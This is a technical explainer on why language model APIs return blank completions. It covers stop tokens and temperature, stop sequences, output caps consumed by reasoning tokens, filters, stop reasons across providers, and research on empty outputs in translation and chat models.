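# Why language model APIs return blank answers, and how to find the cause

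## What happens between a prompt and a blank reply?

A language model API lets a program send text to a language model over the internet and receive the model's text in return. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way, and outside researchers mostly have to use these APIs to study those models. Occasionally, an API reports that a request succeeded but returns no readable answer. Such a reply is a blank completion, and its text field may be an empty string, null or missing.

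Blank replies become a real problem when a benchmark run returns a few hundred of them, because the person running it has to work out whether the model failed, declined, or wrote an answer that got lost on the way back. That requires a rough understanding of how a reply is produced.

### How a model writes, and how it stops

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at roughly 60 to 80 words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The serving software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until something ends the answer.

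A sample in OpenAI's API reference shows the first step of a reply to the prompt "Hello!". The log probability of the token "Hello" is −0.317 and that of "Hi" is −1.319, or about 73% and 27%. The choice between them depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and at T = 0.5 the probability of "Hello" rises to about 88%. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token, although Google Cloud warns that the output may still vary slightly between runs.

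Most tokens stand for text, but a few special tokens mark structure, such as the start of a message, and the API doesn't show them as text. The model ends its turn with one of these, the stop token. Like every other token in the vocabulary, the stop token gets a probability at every step, including the first. If that probability is 2% at the first step for some prompt, about 20 runs in 1,000 will end before a single word at temperature 1, and none will at temperature 0. If it is 60%, temperature 0 produces a blank every time, while temperature 1 still produces an answer in about four runs out of ten.

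Two settings in the request can also end generation. The output cap is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. A stop sequence is a string, chosen by the user, at which the text is cut off. In Google Cloud's example, a model that would have returned code beginning "public static string reverse" returns only "public static string" when "reverse" is the stop sequence. An answer that begins with the stop sequence therefore comes back empty.

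Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before answering. OpenAI puts the number at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. It hides these tokens, bills them as output and counts them against the request's token cap, so a request can reach the cap before the answer begins.

### One request, stage by stage

When a researcher sends a benchmark question to a commercial model, the request starts in the harness, the researcher's own code that sends prompts, stores replies and scores them. The harness sets the cap and the stop sequences and puts together the conversation so far, often using someone else's library. Such a library can leave out part of the conversation. According to Agno's *Gemini Interactions*, the documentation of an agent framework's adapter for Google's models, turning off server-side storage makes the adapter send the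 user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results without the model's earlier plain replies. This doesn't necessarily cause a blank reply, but the model gets a different conversation from the one the researcher intended.

A researcher's requests may pass through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the provider and may alter or filter them. A gateway can drop text and also lose the explanation for why it is missing. The model service run by DigitalOcean, a cloud company, allows three stop reasons in its reply format: `stop`, `length` and `tool_calls`. OpenAI's format also has `content_filter`. If an upstream filter emptied an answer, a service with the shorter list would have to give a stop reason other than `content_filter`.

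The provider may check the prompt with an input filter before the model runs. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model writes nothing, and Google's API can send back a reply with no answer objects, which Google calls "candidates". According to *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for Google's app-building platform Firebase, only a problem with the prompt produces a reply without candidates.

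A prompt that gets through goes to the chat template, which flattens the list of messages into one sequence with special tokens at the boundaries, and then to the tokenizer, which turns the text into token numbers. OpenAI counts these special tokens as part of the prompt, though the user didn't type them. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot from outside. If the template closes a message in the wrong place, or the tokenizer converts ordinary text into a special token, the model may receive a sequence in which its turn is already over.

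When the model then runs, it can pick the stop token first or hit the cap while still reasoning. It may also refuse, meaning that it declines because it was trained to. A refusal normally contains text, so a blank one would be unusual. But OpenAI has a separate `refusal` field beside the ordinary text field, and code that reads only the ordinary one may record a written refusal as a blank.

Next, the decoder drops special tokens and turns the rest back into characters, and a parser sorts the result into reasoning, tool calls and answer. If the model writes its answer in the wrong format, or never closes its reasoning, the parser can reject the text or put it in a field that the application doesn't read. Google's main list of stop reasons includes one for such a failure, a function call that its software can't parse. Firebase adds one for malformed responses in general and another for a tool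 call in a request that enabled no tools.

An output filter may still block an answer that gets this far. Google Cloud leaves the content field empty when this happens. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the company's safety classifiers return refusals with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, so a harness that looks only for failed requests will miss them.

The client library handles the reply last, turning it into objects that a program can use. Libraries often add a shortcut to the text, which the server may not have sent. Google's *Gemini Interactions API* has a field called `output_text` that the library builds by joining the text of the last model output. Third-party libraries also have to keep up with changes to the API. SoftwareMill's Scala library for model APIs decodes unfamiliar step types as "Unknown", and SoftwareMill tells users to handle that case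 explicitly. Code that skips unknown steps also skips any text in them.

The harness then receives the reply and can blank it too. For replies that ended normally, one of Anthropic's code samples returns the first text block, or an empty string if there is none. That's a sensible default for a chat application, but in a benchmark it means you can't tell an empty text block from a missing one.

### Reading the reply

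Cut down to the fields that matter here, a sample reply from OpenAI's reference looks like this:

```json
{
  "choices": [{
    "message": {
      "content": "Hello! How can I assist you today?",
      "refusal": null
    },
    "finish_reason": "stop"
  }],
  "usage": {
    "prompt_tokens": 19,
    "completion_tokens": 10,
    "completion_tokens_details": { "reasoning_tokens": 0 }
  }
}
```

The text is in `content`. The stop reason, which OpenAI calls the finish reason, is `stop`, which means the model ended its turn by itself or reached a stop sequence. `usage` counts the tokens. Seven words and two punctuation marks should make nine tokens, but the model generated ten, none of them reasoning. The tenth is presumably a token that closes the message. OpenAI says that its totals include formatting tokens that never appear in the text, and that the number varies by model. A blank reply can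 therefore use a couple of tokens, and Anthropic describes blank replies of exactly two or three.

Providers differ in whether they include reasoning tokens in the output count. OpenAI includes them in `completion_tokens`. Google's newer API lists them separately, as in a sample reply with 7 input tokens, 20 output tokens and 22 "thought" tokens, for a total of 49. In OpenAI's layout, the same reply would have shown 42 completion tokens. Anyone who uses "output tokens" to check a blank reply for hidden reasoning has to know which convention applies.

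### Ways for a text field to be empty

If the words between the quotation marks in the sample were deleted, the result would be an empty string, which is a text field that exists but holds zero characters. A null marks a field as having no value. OpenAI allows either a string or a null in `content`. The difference matters mostly because trimming the spaces from an empty string works, while trimming a null crashes the program unless the programmer has first replaced the null with an empty string.

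The answer object may also be missing, as when a Google reply has no candidates. Code that reads the first item of the empty list then fails, and the harness may log the error as a fault at the provider. A reply of only whitespace, such as two line breaks, also counts as a blank completion because it holds no readable text. Its length is above zero, so a simple test for emptiness misses it, and it shows up as blank only after something trims it.

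An HTTP error is different from a blank reply. When a server rejects a request or breaks down, it sends a status code in the 400s or 500s with an error message, such as 429 when the user has sent too many requests. Gemini 4 models return a 400 if the request sets `thinkingBudget`, an older option for limiting reasoning. An error can look like a blank if a harness catches it and writes an empty string into the results file. OpenAI's *Get a model response* covers fetching a stored reply, which can contain an error object with a code such as `server_error`. The fetch can return a successful HTTP code even though the generation failed. This is also an error rather than a blank, because the reply records the failure.

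### When a null is normal

Many requests offer the model tools, which are functions the user's program will run for it, such as a weather lookup. A model that calls a tool returns the function's name and arguments, often with no text. In OpenAI's example, the user asks about the weather in Boston. The reply has a null in `content`, a call to `get_current_weather` and the finish reason `tool_calls`, and it used 17 completion tokens. Google's equivalent has a function call, no text output and the status `requires_action`. Both replies are normal. The program is supposed to run the function and send back the result, and the text comes after that. A count of blank completions should exclude these replies, and a harness that can't run tools probably shouldn't offer any.

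Streaming also produces harmless nulls. In a streamed reply, the server sends the text in pieces as the model generates it, and the stop reason can't be known until the end. Anthropic sends a null `stop_reason` in the opening event and the real value in a later one. OpenAI calls the pieces chunks, and its *Chat* allows the text and the finish reason to be null in any of them. *Auto tool call streaming differentiation is unintuitive*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains a GPT-4.1 chunk in which both are null and a tool call has begun, but its arguments are still an empty string. If the user has asked for token counts, the last chunk can have an empty `choices` list. A harness that saves only the first or last piece, instead of joining them all, can record a good answer as blank.

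### The main stop reasons

OpenAI and Google each offer an older and a newer API. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for reasoning models but still supports Chat Completions, the format of the sample above. Google has recommended its Interactions API for new projects since June 2026, and the older generateContent API is now "legacy" but fully supported. The table uses each company's older format because it gives one stop reason per answer, as Anthropic's Messages API does. The table omits the common prefix from Google's values.

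| What ended generation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ended its turn | `stop` | `end_turn` | `STOP` |
| The text reached a stop sequence | `stop` | `stop_sequence` | `STOP` |
| The output cap ran out | `length` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| The model called a tool | `tool_calls` | `tool_use` | no separate value |
| A filter or classifier stepped in | `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `BLOCKLIST` and others |
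| The server paused, and the user can resume | no value | `pause_turn` | `CONTINUATION` |

Only Anthropic distinguishes between the causes in the first two rows. At OpenAI and Google, a blank reply with the reason `stop` may come from the model's own stop token or from a stop sequence that the researcher set and forgot. Google also uses `OTHER` for reasons that the rest of its list doesn't cover. If Google's finish reason is empty, the model is still generating, according to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*.

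`CONTINUATION` is new with Gemini 4. The server stops after 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 in a streamed reply, and returns a code that the next request can use to continue the reply. Google's library sends that request automatically by default. A harness that calls the API directly has to send it itself, or it stores an unfinished reply.

Newer APIs divide this information differently. When OpenAI's Responses API marks a reply as `incomplete`, it gives a reason, such as `max_output_tokens` or `content_filter`. Google's Interactions API gives the whole exchange a status, such as `completed`, `incomplete` or `failed`, but no status is specific to filters.

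A reply can have a normal stop reason and still contain no text. Anthropic lists "valid content" as a feature of every reply that has a stop reason, but the same page includes advice on handling empty replies marked `end_turn`. The stop reason may also be wrong, either because the software that attached it made an error or because a gateway changed it on the way.

### Candidate causes

For any one blank, then, the candidates are these:

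- The harness sent a damaged conversation, or set a stop sequence that matched at the very start of the answer.
- A gateway dropped or filtered the text, with or without changing the stop reason.
- An input filter blocked the prompt, so the model never ran.
- The chat template or the tokenizer garbled the prompt.
- The model generated the stop token before any text.
- The model used up the output cap on reasoning or other invisible tokens.
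- Training to decline made the model fall silent, or the model declined in words that went to another field.
- The model generated only whitespace, or tokens that decode to nothing visible.
- The parser rejected the answer or filed it as reasoning or as a tool call.
- An output filter removed a finished or half-finished answer.
- The client library or the harness lost the text, misread a stream, or stored an error or a normal tool call as an empty string.

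## Why would a model end its turn before writing anything?

For a given prompt, the probability that a model ends its turn before writing anything is the probability that the stop token comes first:

P(blank | prompt) = P(first token is the stop token | prompt)

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) proves that sampling a token when the stop token is one of the options is equivalent to first deciding whether to stop and then, if the model continues, picking one of the other tokens. If the stop token has a probability of 0.30 at the first step, the chance of a blank answer is therefore 30%, however the other 70% is divided among the possible first words. If the model reasons before it answers, the relevant step is the first one after the reasoning, so the chance of a blank also depends on the reasoning.

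### How temperature changes the rate

Suppose that, for one prompt, the stop token has a probability of 0.30 of coming first. The most likely opening words are "The" at 0.25, "It" at 0.20 and "A" at 0.15, and ten rarer words have 0.01 each. For a second prompt, "The" has 0.30, the stop token has 0.25, and the other probabilities are the same. The table shows the share of runs that return a blank answer.

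| Temperature | First prompt (stop token 0.30, "The" 0.25) | Second prompt (stop token 0.25, "The" 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 26% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the two prompts give blank answers at similar rates. At temperature 0, the first always gives a blank and the second never does, because the software picks the most probable token even when another is almost as probable.

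A prompt that returns 100 blanks in 100 runs at temperature 0 may get an answer 70% of the time at temperature 1. Each run at temperature 0 only tests whether the stop token is the most likely first token, so the results would be the same whether its probability was 30% or 99%. The 100 blanks therefore don't show a strong preference for stopping. The stop token can also be the most likely at well below 30%. If the model could open its answer in dozens of ways, each with a probability of 4% or less, a stop token at 5% would make the prompt blank on every run. Repeats at temperature 1 are more informative. If the stop probability were 30%, ten blanks out of ten would happen about six times in a million, so a researcher who saw that could conclude that the real probability was much higher.

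Many services also remove rare tokens before drawing the next one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-p sampling as the default in the chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. For the first prompt above, a threshold of 0.9 would remove the ten rare words and raise the blank rate at temperature 1 from 30% to 33%. If a stop token had a probability of 2% and ranked behind words that already added up to 0.9, it would be removed too, and the blank could never occur.

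A blank that goes away at a higher temperature can also come from a reasoning loop that reached the token limit. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) reports that 27 of 1,500 calls to the model MiniMax M2.5 at temperature 0 came back empty, and 25 of them completed when rerun at temperature 1. The stop reason was `length`, because the model had repeated the same paragraph of reasoning until it hit a ceiling of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens. Always choosing the most probable token encourages such loops, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. The token count is enough to tell the two causes apart, since a first-token stop without reasoning uses only a few tokens.

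### Why the empty output can be the most probable one

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each added token lowers it. Suppose an answer to the first prompt starts with "The", which has a probability of 0.25, and continues for 20 more tokens, including the stop token, each with a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.03. The blank answer is only one token long and has a probability of 0.30. It is therefore about ten times as probable as this particular answer, even though 70% of runs at temperature 1 produce some answer.

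The blank would still be more probable than that answer if the stop token had a probability of only 0.04. At temperature 0, however, the software chooses the most probable next token rather than the most probable whole answer, so it picks "The", at 0.25, over the stop token and continues. A model's most probable complete output can therefore be quite different from the output it normally produces, and much of the research on empty outputs is about the most probable one.

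That research began in machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) took a model trained to translate English into German and looked for its most probable translation of each of 2,169 news sentences. Translation software usually relies on beam search, which can miss the most probable translation because it extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the best few. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds the most probable one. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one it had found.

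Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The same model produced no empty translations when it took the top token at each step, or when beam search kept ten candidates. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. In three other translation systems, the empty output was the most probable for 25.8% to 47.7% of the sentences. This happened more often with longer sentences, and almost always with those above 40 tokens. Setting a minimum length didn't help much, because many of the most probable translations were then only a little longer than the minimum. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models had a serious flaw, which imperfect searching happened to hide.

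Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to searching for the single most probable output. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence, at the equivalent of temperature 1, from models covering six language directions. On sentences like those in the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% of inputs, depending on the direction, produced at least one empty translation. Those inputs produced an average of 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. An empty output can be the most probable one and still be this rare because the model spreads the rest of the probability over a huge number of translations.

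*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives two reasons why a model assigns noticeable probability to an empty output even though its training data contained no empty translations. One is label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. The loss per token is small, but it multiplies over the length of the translation. For a typical 20-word translation from German, the paper's figures imply a probability of about 1 in 3,000 without smoothing, compared with 1 in 7,600 for the empty output. With smoothing, the translation's probability drops to 1 in 27,000, below the empty output's 1 in 12,000.

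Smoothing can't be the main cause, though, because 43% of translations from German were still empty without it, compared with 52.5% with it. (These figures come from a beam search with 512 candidates, wide enough to find the empty output.) The second reason is that the same token ends sentences of every length. The model learns that this token is common, so it gives the token some probability even in the first position, where it never occurred in training. When Shi and colleagues gave each output length its own end token, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Chat models also end long and short answers in the same way, so they could plausibly have the same problem, but Shi and colleagues tested only translation systems.

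The number of acceptable answers also matters. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites work by Forster and colleagues on models that inflect single words. That task has essentially one right answer, and the problem of bad top-ranked outputs didn't seem to arise. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) turns this into a general argument. Suppose a writing task has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers, but one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty one. A perfectly trained model would then give each bad output a higher probability than any single good answer, though sampling from it would still produce a bad output only once in a trillion runs. With only 20 good answers, bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the training data before each was more probable than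 any single good answer.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on language models, using 1,000 instructions from a public dataset. The empty output ranked first for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model (trained only to continue text). For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts for which LLaMA ranked another output first were mostly factual questions with one answer.

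None of these percentages measures how often an API will return a blank. A chat service that picks one token at a time works like Stahlberg and Byrne's model did when it took the top token at each step, which produced no blanks in 2,169 sentences. At temperature 0, a blank occurs only if the stop token is more probable than any other first token. For that to happen, something in the prompt or the training has to make the turn look finished. The clearest documented case comes from a commercial provider.

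### Empty replies after tool results

Anthropic describes its model Claude returning blank answers of two or three tokens, marked `end_turn`, particularly after tool results. In the company's example, a user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678. Claude calls a calculator, and the user's program sends the result, 6912, back in a user message. The mistake is adding a text block, such as "Here's the result", after the tool result in the same message.

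According to Anthropic, when text follows each tool result, the conversation shows a pattern of the user speaking at that point, so Claude ends its turn to let the user speak. This history makes the stop token very probable where the answer should begin. Anything placed after the tool results also closes the assistant's turn, and if a tool on Anthropic's own servers is still waiting to run, the request can fail with a 400 error instead of returning a blank.

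The other common cause is that a program sends Claude's finished answer back to it without adding anything. The conversation already ends with a complete reply, so Claude has nothing left to write.

Developers tend to retry after a blank, but Anthropic warns that sending the empty reply back won't help. That reply adds no text, so the model gets essentially the same conversation and is about as likely to produce the stop token first. At temperature 0, the result will almost certainly be another blank. At temperature 1, the model samples again on each attempt, so the chance of getting an answer depends on the stop token's probability. If that probability is 0.30, a single retry of the original request works 70% of the time, but if it is 0.95, getting an answer takes 20 attempts on average. Anthropic gives no rates, but its advice makes most sense if the probability is high in these cases.

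The recommended fix is to send the tool result with no text after it. If the reply is still empty, the program can add a new user message such as "Please continue", which changes the probability of the stop token. Anthropic calls this a last resort. In a benchmark, it has the added drawback of giving the model a slightly different prompt from the one other models received.

Anthropic says that Claude returns a blank reply when it "determines" that its turn is complete. That word suggests a decision, but a high probability on the end-of-turn token is enough to produce the same reply. The explanation also covers a fairly narrow set of conversations. A benchmark that sends one question at a time, with no tools and no earlier replies, contains neither of the two patterns, so its blank replies need another explanation.

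### Prompts that look finished

A single prompt can also lead a model to stop immediately if it looks like a finished document. Cheng and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions in three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of their coding prompts ended with a closing code fence, the three backticks that end a block of code, and the base models often returned nothing for these. They suggest this is probably because closing backticks often come at the end of a document in the training data, so the models treated the text as finished. They removed the backticks by hand before running the experiment.

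They don't report how often the blanks occurred or test the explanation separately, but it fits how base models work. A base model is trained to continue documents, and when a document looks complete, the most natural continuation is to end it. The same models sometimes added a sentence to the question instead of answering it. Given a story about an overworked student who didn't know how to solve her problem, base Llama wrote only "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" Chat models are trained heavily to answer, and the chat template marks where the user's text stops, so a trailing fence should affect them less. If you send raw text to a base model, it's worth checking the last few characters of the prompt.

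Unfamiliar formatting can have a similar effect on a chat model. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. They added 12 special tokens to its vocabulary to mark the start and end of each kind of instruction and of the model's own response. Their evaluation script deleted the end-of-response marker and everything after it, so it stored an empty string if the model generated that marker among its first tokens.

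Before any training on the new marker tokens, the model returned blanks for 50.9% of prompts with conflicting instructions and 43.7% of harmless prompts in the same format. After a first round of training, on example answers, the rates were 51.7% and 47.6%. Both fell to zero after a second round, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When Bolliger and Jäger rewrote the conflict scenarios as plain text without the markers, the untrained model returned no blanks and the partly trained one only 1%. So the format caused nearly all of the blanks, and the model could answer the same kind of material in a familiar form.

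They attribute the blanks to under-trained models that produce the end marker too early, but there may be another cause. In a small trial, they also gave the marked-up prompts to the original model, and it too returned empty strings for most of them. Its tokenizer splits the new markers into ordinary pieces of text, so it had no single token for the end marker. Its ordinary stop token may have caused at least some of those blanks.

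### Stop sequences that match at once

The deletion in Bolliger and Jäger's script works much like a stop sequence that the user has set. In both cases the model may have been about to write a full answer, or may even have written one, and the software throws it away because of how it begins. Stop sequences therefore add a second term to the probability of a blank:

P(blank | prompt) = P(stop token first) + P(answer begins with a stop sequence)

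The second term can be large even for a model that never stops early. Suppose a harness for coding questions sets three backticks as a stop sequence, because it was written for base models that continue a block of code and then close it. A chat model that opens its answer with a code fence matches the sequence immediately, and the harness records a blank. A line break used as a stop sequence causes the same problem if the model starts its answer on a new line. If the model begins with "Here is the function:", the harness keeps at least that sentence, but if it goes straight to the code, the harness records a blank, although the code may be correct in both cases.

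Temperature affects these blanks in the same way as the others. If the top-ranked opening is a code fence, temperature 0 produces a blank on every run, which the researcher may mistake for a refusal. Rewording the question can make the blank disappear because it leads the model to open with a sentence instead.

Anthropic's API returns a separate stop reason when a stop sequence matches, which makes these blanks easy to spot, and its `stop_sequence` field contains the string that matched. OpenAI's and Google's stop reasons don't reveal a match, so the researcher has to check the request for stop sequences. The safest fix is to send no stop sequences and have the harness cut the text afterwards, keeping the full answer on file.

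## How can a token limit leave no answer at all?

The output cap stops generation no matter what the model is writing. An older chat model begins its answer with the first token, so a cap that is too low cuts the answer short. A reasoning model that reaches the cap while still reasoning never starts its answer. In *What is going on with the GPT-5 API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that earlier GPT models all returned truncated text at the cap, whereas GPT-5 returned nothing.

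The model doesn't shorten its reasoning to fit the token cap because, as a user points out in *Is anyone experiencing issues with GPT-5 Nano returning no output?*, it has no information about the cap. Another user in that thread raised the cap from 250 to 1,000 tokens, and the reasoning still used all of them.

### Reasoning length, answer length and cap

Let R be the number of reasoning tokens the model would generate if nothing stopped it, A the length of its answer in tokens (including the stop token), and B the cap. There are three possible results:

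- If R ≥ B, the reply is blank.
- If R < B and R + A > B, the answer breaks off after B − R tokens.
- If R + A ≤ B, the answer is complete.

The model therefore writes max(0, min(A, B − R)) tokens of its answer. An older model has R = 0, so it writes at least one token of its answer under any cap.

Suppose a researcher sets a cap of 1,000 tokens and tries three versions of the same physics problem.

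| Prompt | R | A | R + A | Result with B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original problem | 700 | 250 | 950 | Complete |
| With "Explain each step" added | 700 | 400 | 1,100 | Cut off after 300 tokens of the answer |
| With "Check your result by a second method" added | 1,050 | 250 | 1,300 | Blank |

The prompts differ by only a few words, and a cap of 1,300 tokens would have been enough for all three. A researcher who looked only at the text might conclude that the model refuses to check its own work.

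When an answer breaks off in the middle, the researcher can tell that the cap is too low. This rarely happens on benchmarks with short answers, because an answer can break off only if R falls within A tokens of the cap. In the first version of the physics problem, that means any R from 751 to 999. If the answer is a single letter and a stop token, R would have to be exactly 999, and the letter would still arrive. Almost all responses on a multiple-choice benchmark are therefore either complete or blank. The reasoning can also be much longer than the answer. The user who complained about GPT-5 reported that GPT-5 Nano needed 2,000 tokens to produce a list of six phrases.

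R varies from run to run when the model samples its tokens, so the chance of a blank for a given prompt is the chance that R reaches B. The researcher often can't remove this variation by setting the temperature to 0, because the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all reject a temperature setting, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026).

*Responses API*, a forum thread from February 2026, shows how much the result can depend on small differences. A user ran the same prompt on GPT-5.2-codex, an OpenAI coding model, at two caps and three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. *Responses API* (2026) gives the number of blanks in five runs of each combination:

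| Reasoning effort | Cap of 350 | Cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| High | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to separate low effort from medium, but the difference between low and high is clear. The prompt was about SSRF, a web security vulnerability, so someone who saw only the blanks might have suspected a refusal, but the reason listed in the replies was the token limit.

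A short prompt doesn't guarantee short reasoning either. The same user asked the model to run the unit tests in a repository and list the failures, but gave it no tools. At high effort, all five replies were blank even with a cap of 800 tokens.

The usage record for a blank reply doesn't show how large a cap the prompt needed. The model stops at B, so if it used 800 reasoning tokens under a cap of 800, R was at least 800 but could have been 810 or 20,000. The user who raised the cap from 250 to 1,000 tokens had this problem, because each blank reply showed only that the latest cap was too low.

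### What OpenAI documents

According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, if a request to the Responses API reaches the token limit, the reply has the status `incomplete`, and its `incomplete_details` field gives the reason `max_output_tokens`. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has produced any visible text, in which case the user still pays for the input and the reasoning.

The guide's sample code requests a short script and sets a cap of only 300 tokens. It first checks the status and the reason, then looks for text. It prints any text it finds as partial output, and if there is none, it prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning". In the replies that the GPT-5.2-codex user reported, the output list contained a reasoning item but no message item, so the library's shortcut for reading the text returned an empty string.

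A reply can also be cut off before it reaches the cap. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the prompt. If the window is 200,000 tokens and the prompt uses 190,000, only 10,000 are left for the reasoning and answer, even if the request allows 25,000. OpenAI returns the same status and reason in this case, so `max_output_tokens` doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher set the limit too low. Long conversations make this more likely with the GPT-5.6 models, which by default keep available reasoning from earlier turns in the context.

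The model can also write some visible text before it has finished reasoning. OpenAI suggests asking for a short preamble when users are waiting, so that they see something sooner. If the model then reaches the token limit while it is still reasoning, the reply contains a sentence such as "I'll compare the options first" but no answer. A benchmark that tests only for empty strings will miss this failure, but the status will still be `incomplete`.

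That status isn't always reliable, though. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reports a GPT-5 reply that hit the cap but wasn't marked as incomplete and had a null in `incomplete_details`. Another test in the thread used GPT-5 mini at low effort with a cap of 30. The reply gave the correct reason, but its usage record showed zero output tokens. A blank caused by the cap can therefore look like one that used no output tokens, so it's worth saving the status, the reason and the token counts together.

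Some users don't know that their request has a token limit. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes a team that was moving a chat application to the newer API and streaming the replies. When a prompt needed complex reasoning, the stream contained reasoning events but no text. The team found the cause when they noticed that the stalled replies always used exactly 2,048 output tokens, which turned out to be a default limit.

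The same event can produce an error instead of a blank answer. Cavanaugh (2026), in *Could not finish the message*, describes requests to GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud that failed with a 400 error and a message to try again with a higher `max_tokens`.

### The GPT-5 cap test

In the cases so far, the model presumably never reached its answer. A user test of GPT-5 raises the possibility that OpenAI's older Chat Completions API also withholds answers that the model has begun to write. The user asked what a checkerboard image would be useful for, set the reasoning effort to `minimal`, and sent the request with three different caps. The developer message, which contains the application's own instructions, told the model that its thinking time was not limited. *GPT-5 on "minimal"* reports the results:

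| Cap | Output tokens | Counted as reasoning | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | None |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | None |
| 700 | 508 | 0 | Full answer of 499 tokens |

The user observed these figures and infers from them that GPT-5 was writing the answer in all three runs, and that the API discarded any incomplete answer and billed it as reasoning. If the model had used no reasoning and 508 answer tokens each time, the API should have returned most of the answer under a 400-token cap.

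The result at 600 is harder to explain, because a 508-token answer would have fit. The user notes that this request sometimes completed, so the length must vary. In the blank run, the model generated at least 600 tokens, but the usage record can't show whether they were a longer answer or reasoning.

Another user in the thread thinks it was reasoning. GPT-5 may reason even at `minimal`, especially when the prompt encourages it to, and this user had sometimes waited 30 seconds for an empty reply. The suggested check was to ask a question with a one-word answer, since any large token count would have to be reasoning. The thread doesn't include a result. The test had only one reported run at each cap, so it can't rule out that GPT-5 reasoned at length twice and not at all the third time.

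Later evidence makes withholding more plausible. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user asked GPT-5.4 to explain relativity with reasoning switched off. Without a token cap, the model returned normal text and the usage record showed no reasoning. With a cap of 100 tokens, it returned an empty string with the finish reason `length`, and the record showed 100 reasoning tokens. A second user confirmed the behavior and found that a similar request to the Responses API, also capped at 100, returned text and used no reasoning tokens.

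The user who started the thread concluded that setting a cap makes the API ignore the instruction not to reason. A third participant gave the withholding explanation and described a pattern that supports it. If an answer reliably takes about 500 tokens, caps of 300, 400 and 500 return nothing, and a somewhat higher cap returns the whole answer. If the cap had switched reasoning back on, completed replies should also show reasoning tokens, but the GPT-5 reply under a cap of 700 showed none.

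This participant also believes that OpenAI doesn't report reasoning below 128 tokens, so a reported zero could mean up to 127 tokens, but that isn't enough to fill a cap of 400. Withholding is therefore the better explanation of these reports, though they don't prove it. The complaints concern replies that arrive all at once. Streaming the same request might settle the question, because any text the model starts to write should appear before the cap stops it.

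If the explanation is right, any of these requests with R + A > B would return a blank reply, even when it should have returned a partial answer. The reasoning token count would also include the discarded text, so it would no longer measure reasoning alone. A researcher who sees 400 reasoning tokens under a cap of 400 couldn't tell whether the model was still reasoning or had nearly finished its answer.

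The last poster in the GPT-5.4 thread recommends the Responses API and says engineers are looking into the problem. A user in *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2* attributes that post to OpenAI, and reports that two days later the API still left out the partial text and counted it as reasoning. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since fixed this. Its current guide uses the Responses API in the code for handling incomplete replies. The exact GPT-5.4 test can't be repeated on the newest models, because reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

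### Research projects that ran into the cap

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested whether a model gives better answers when its prompt includes extracts from an ontology (a structured collection of concepts and their relations). O'Hare put 117 questions to Qwen3.8-27B twice, once with the extracts and once without, under a cap of 1,536 tokens. Of the 234 replies, 42 (18%) were blank because the model had used all its tokens on reasoning. The model ran on O'Hare's own hardware, so no commercial provider could have filtered or withheld the answers.

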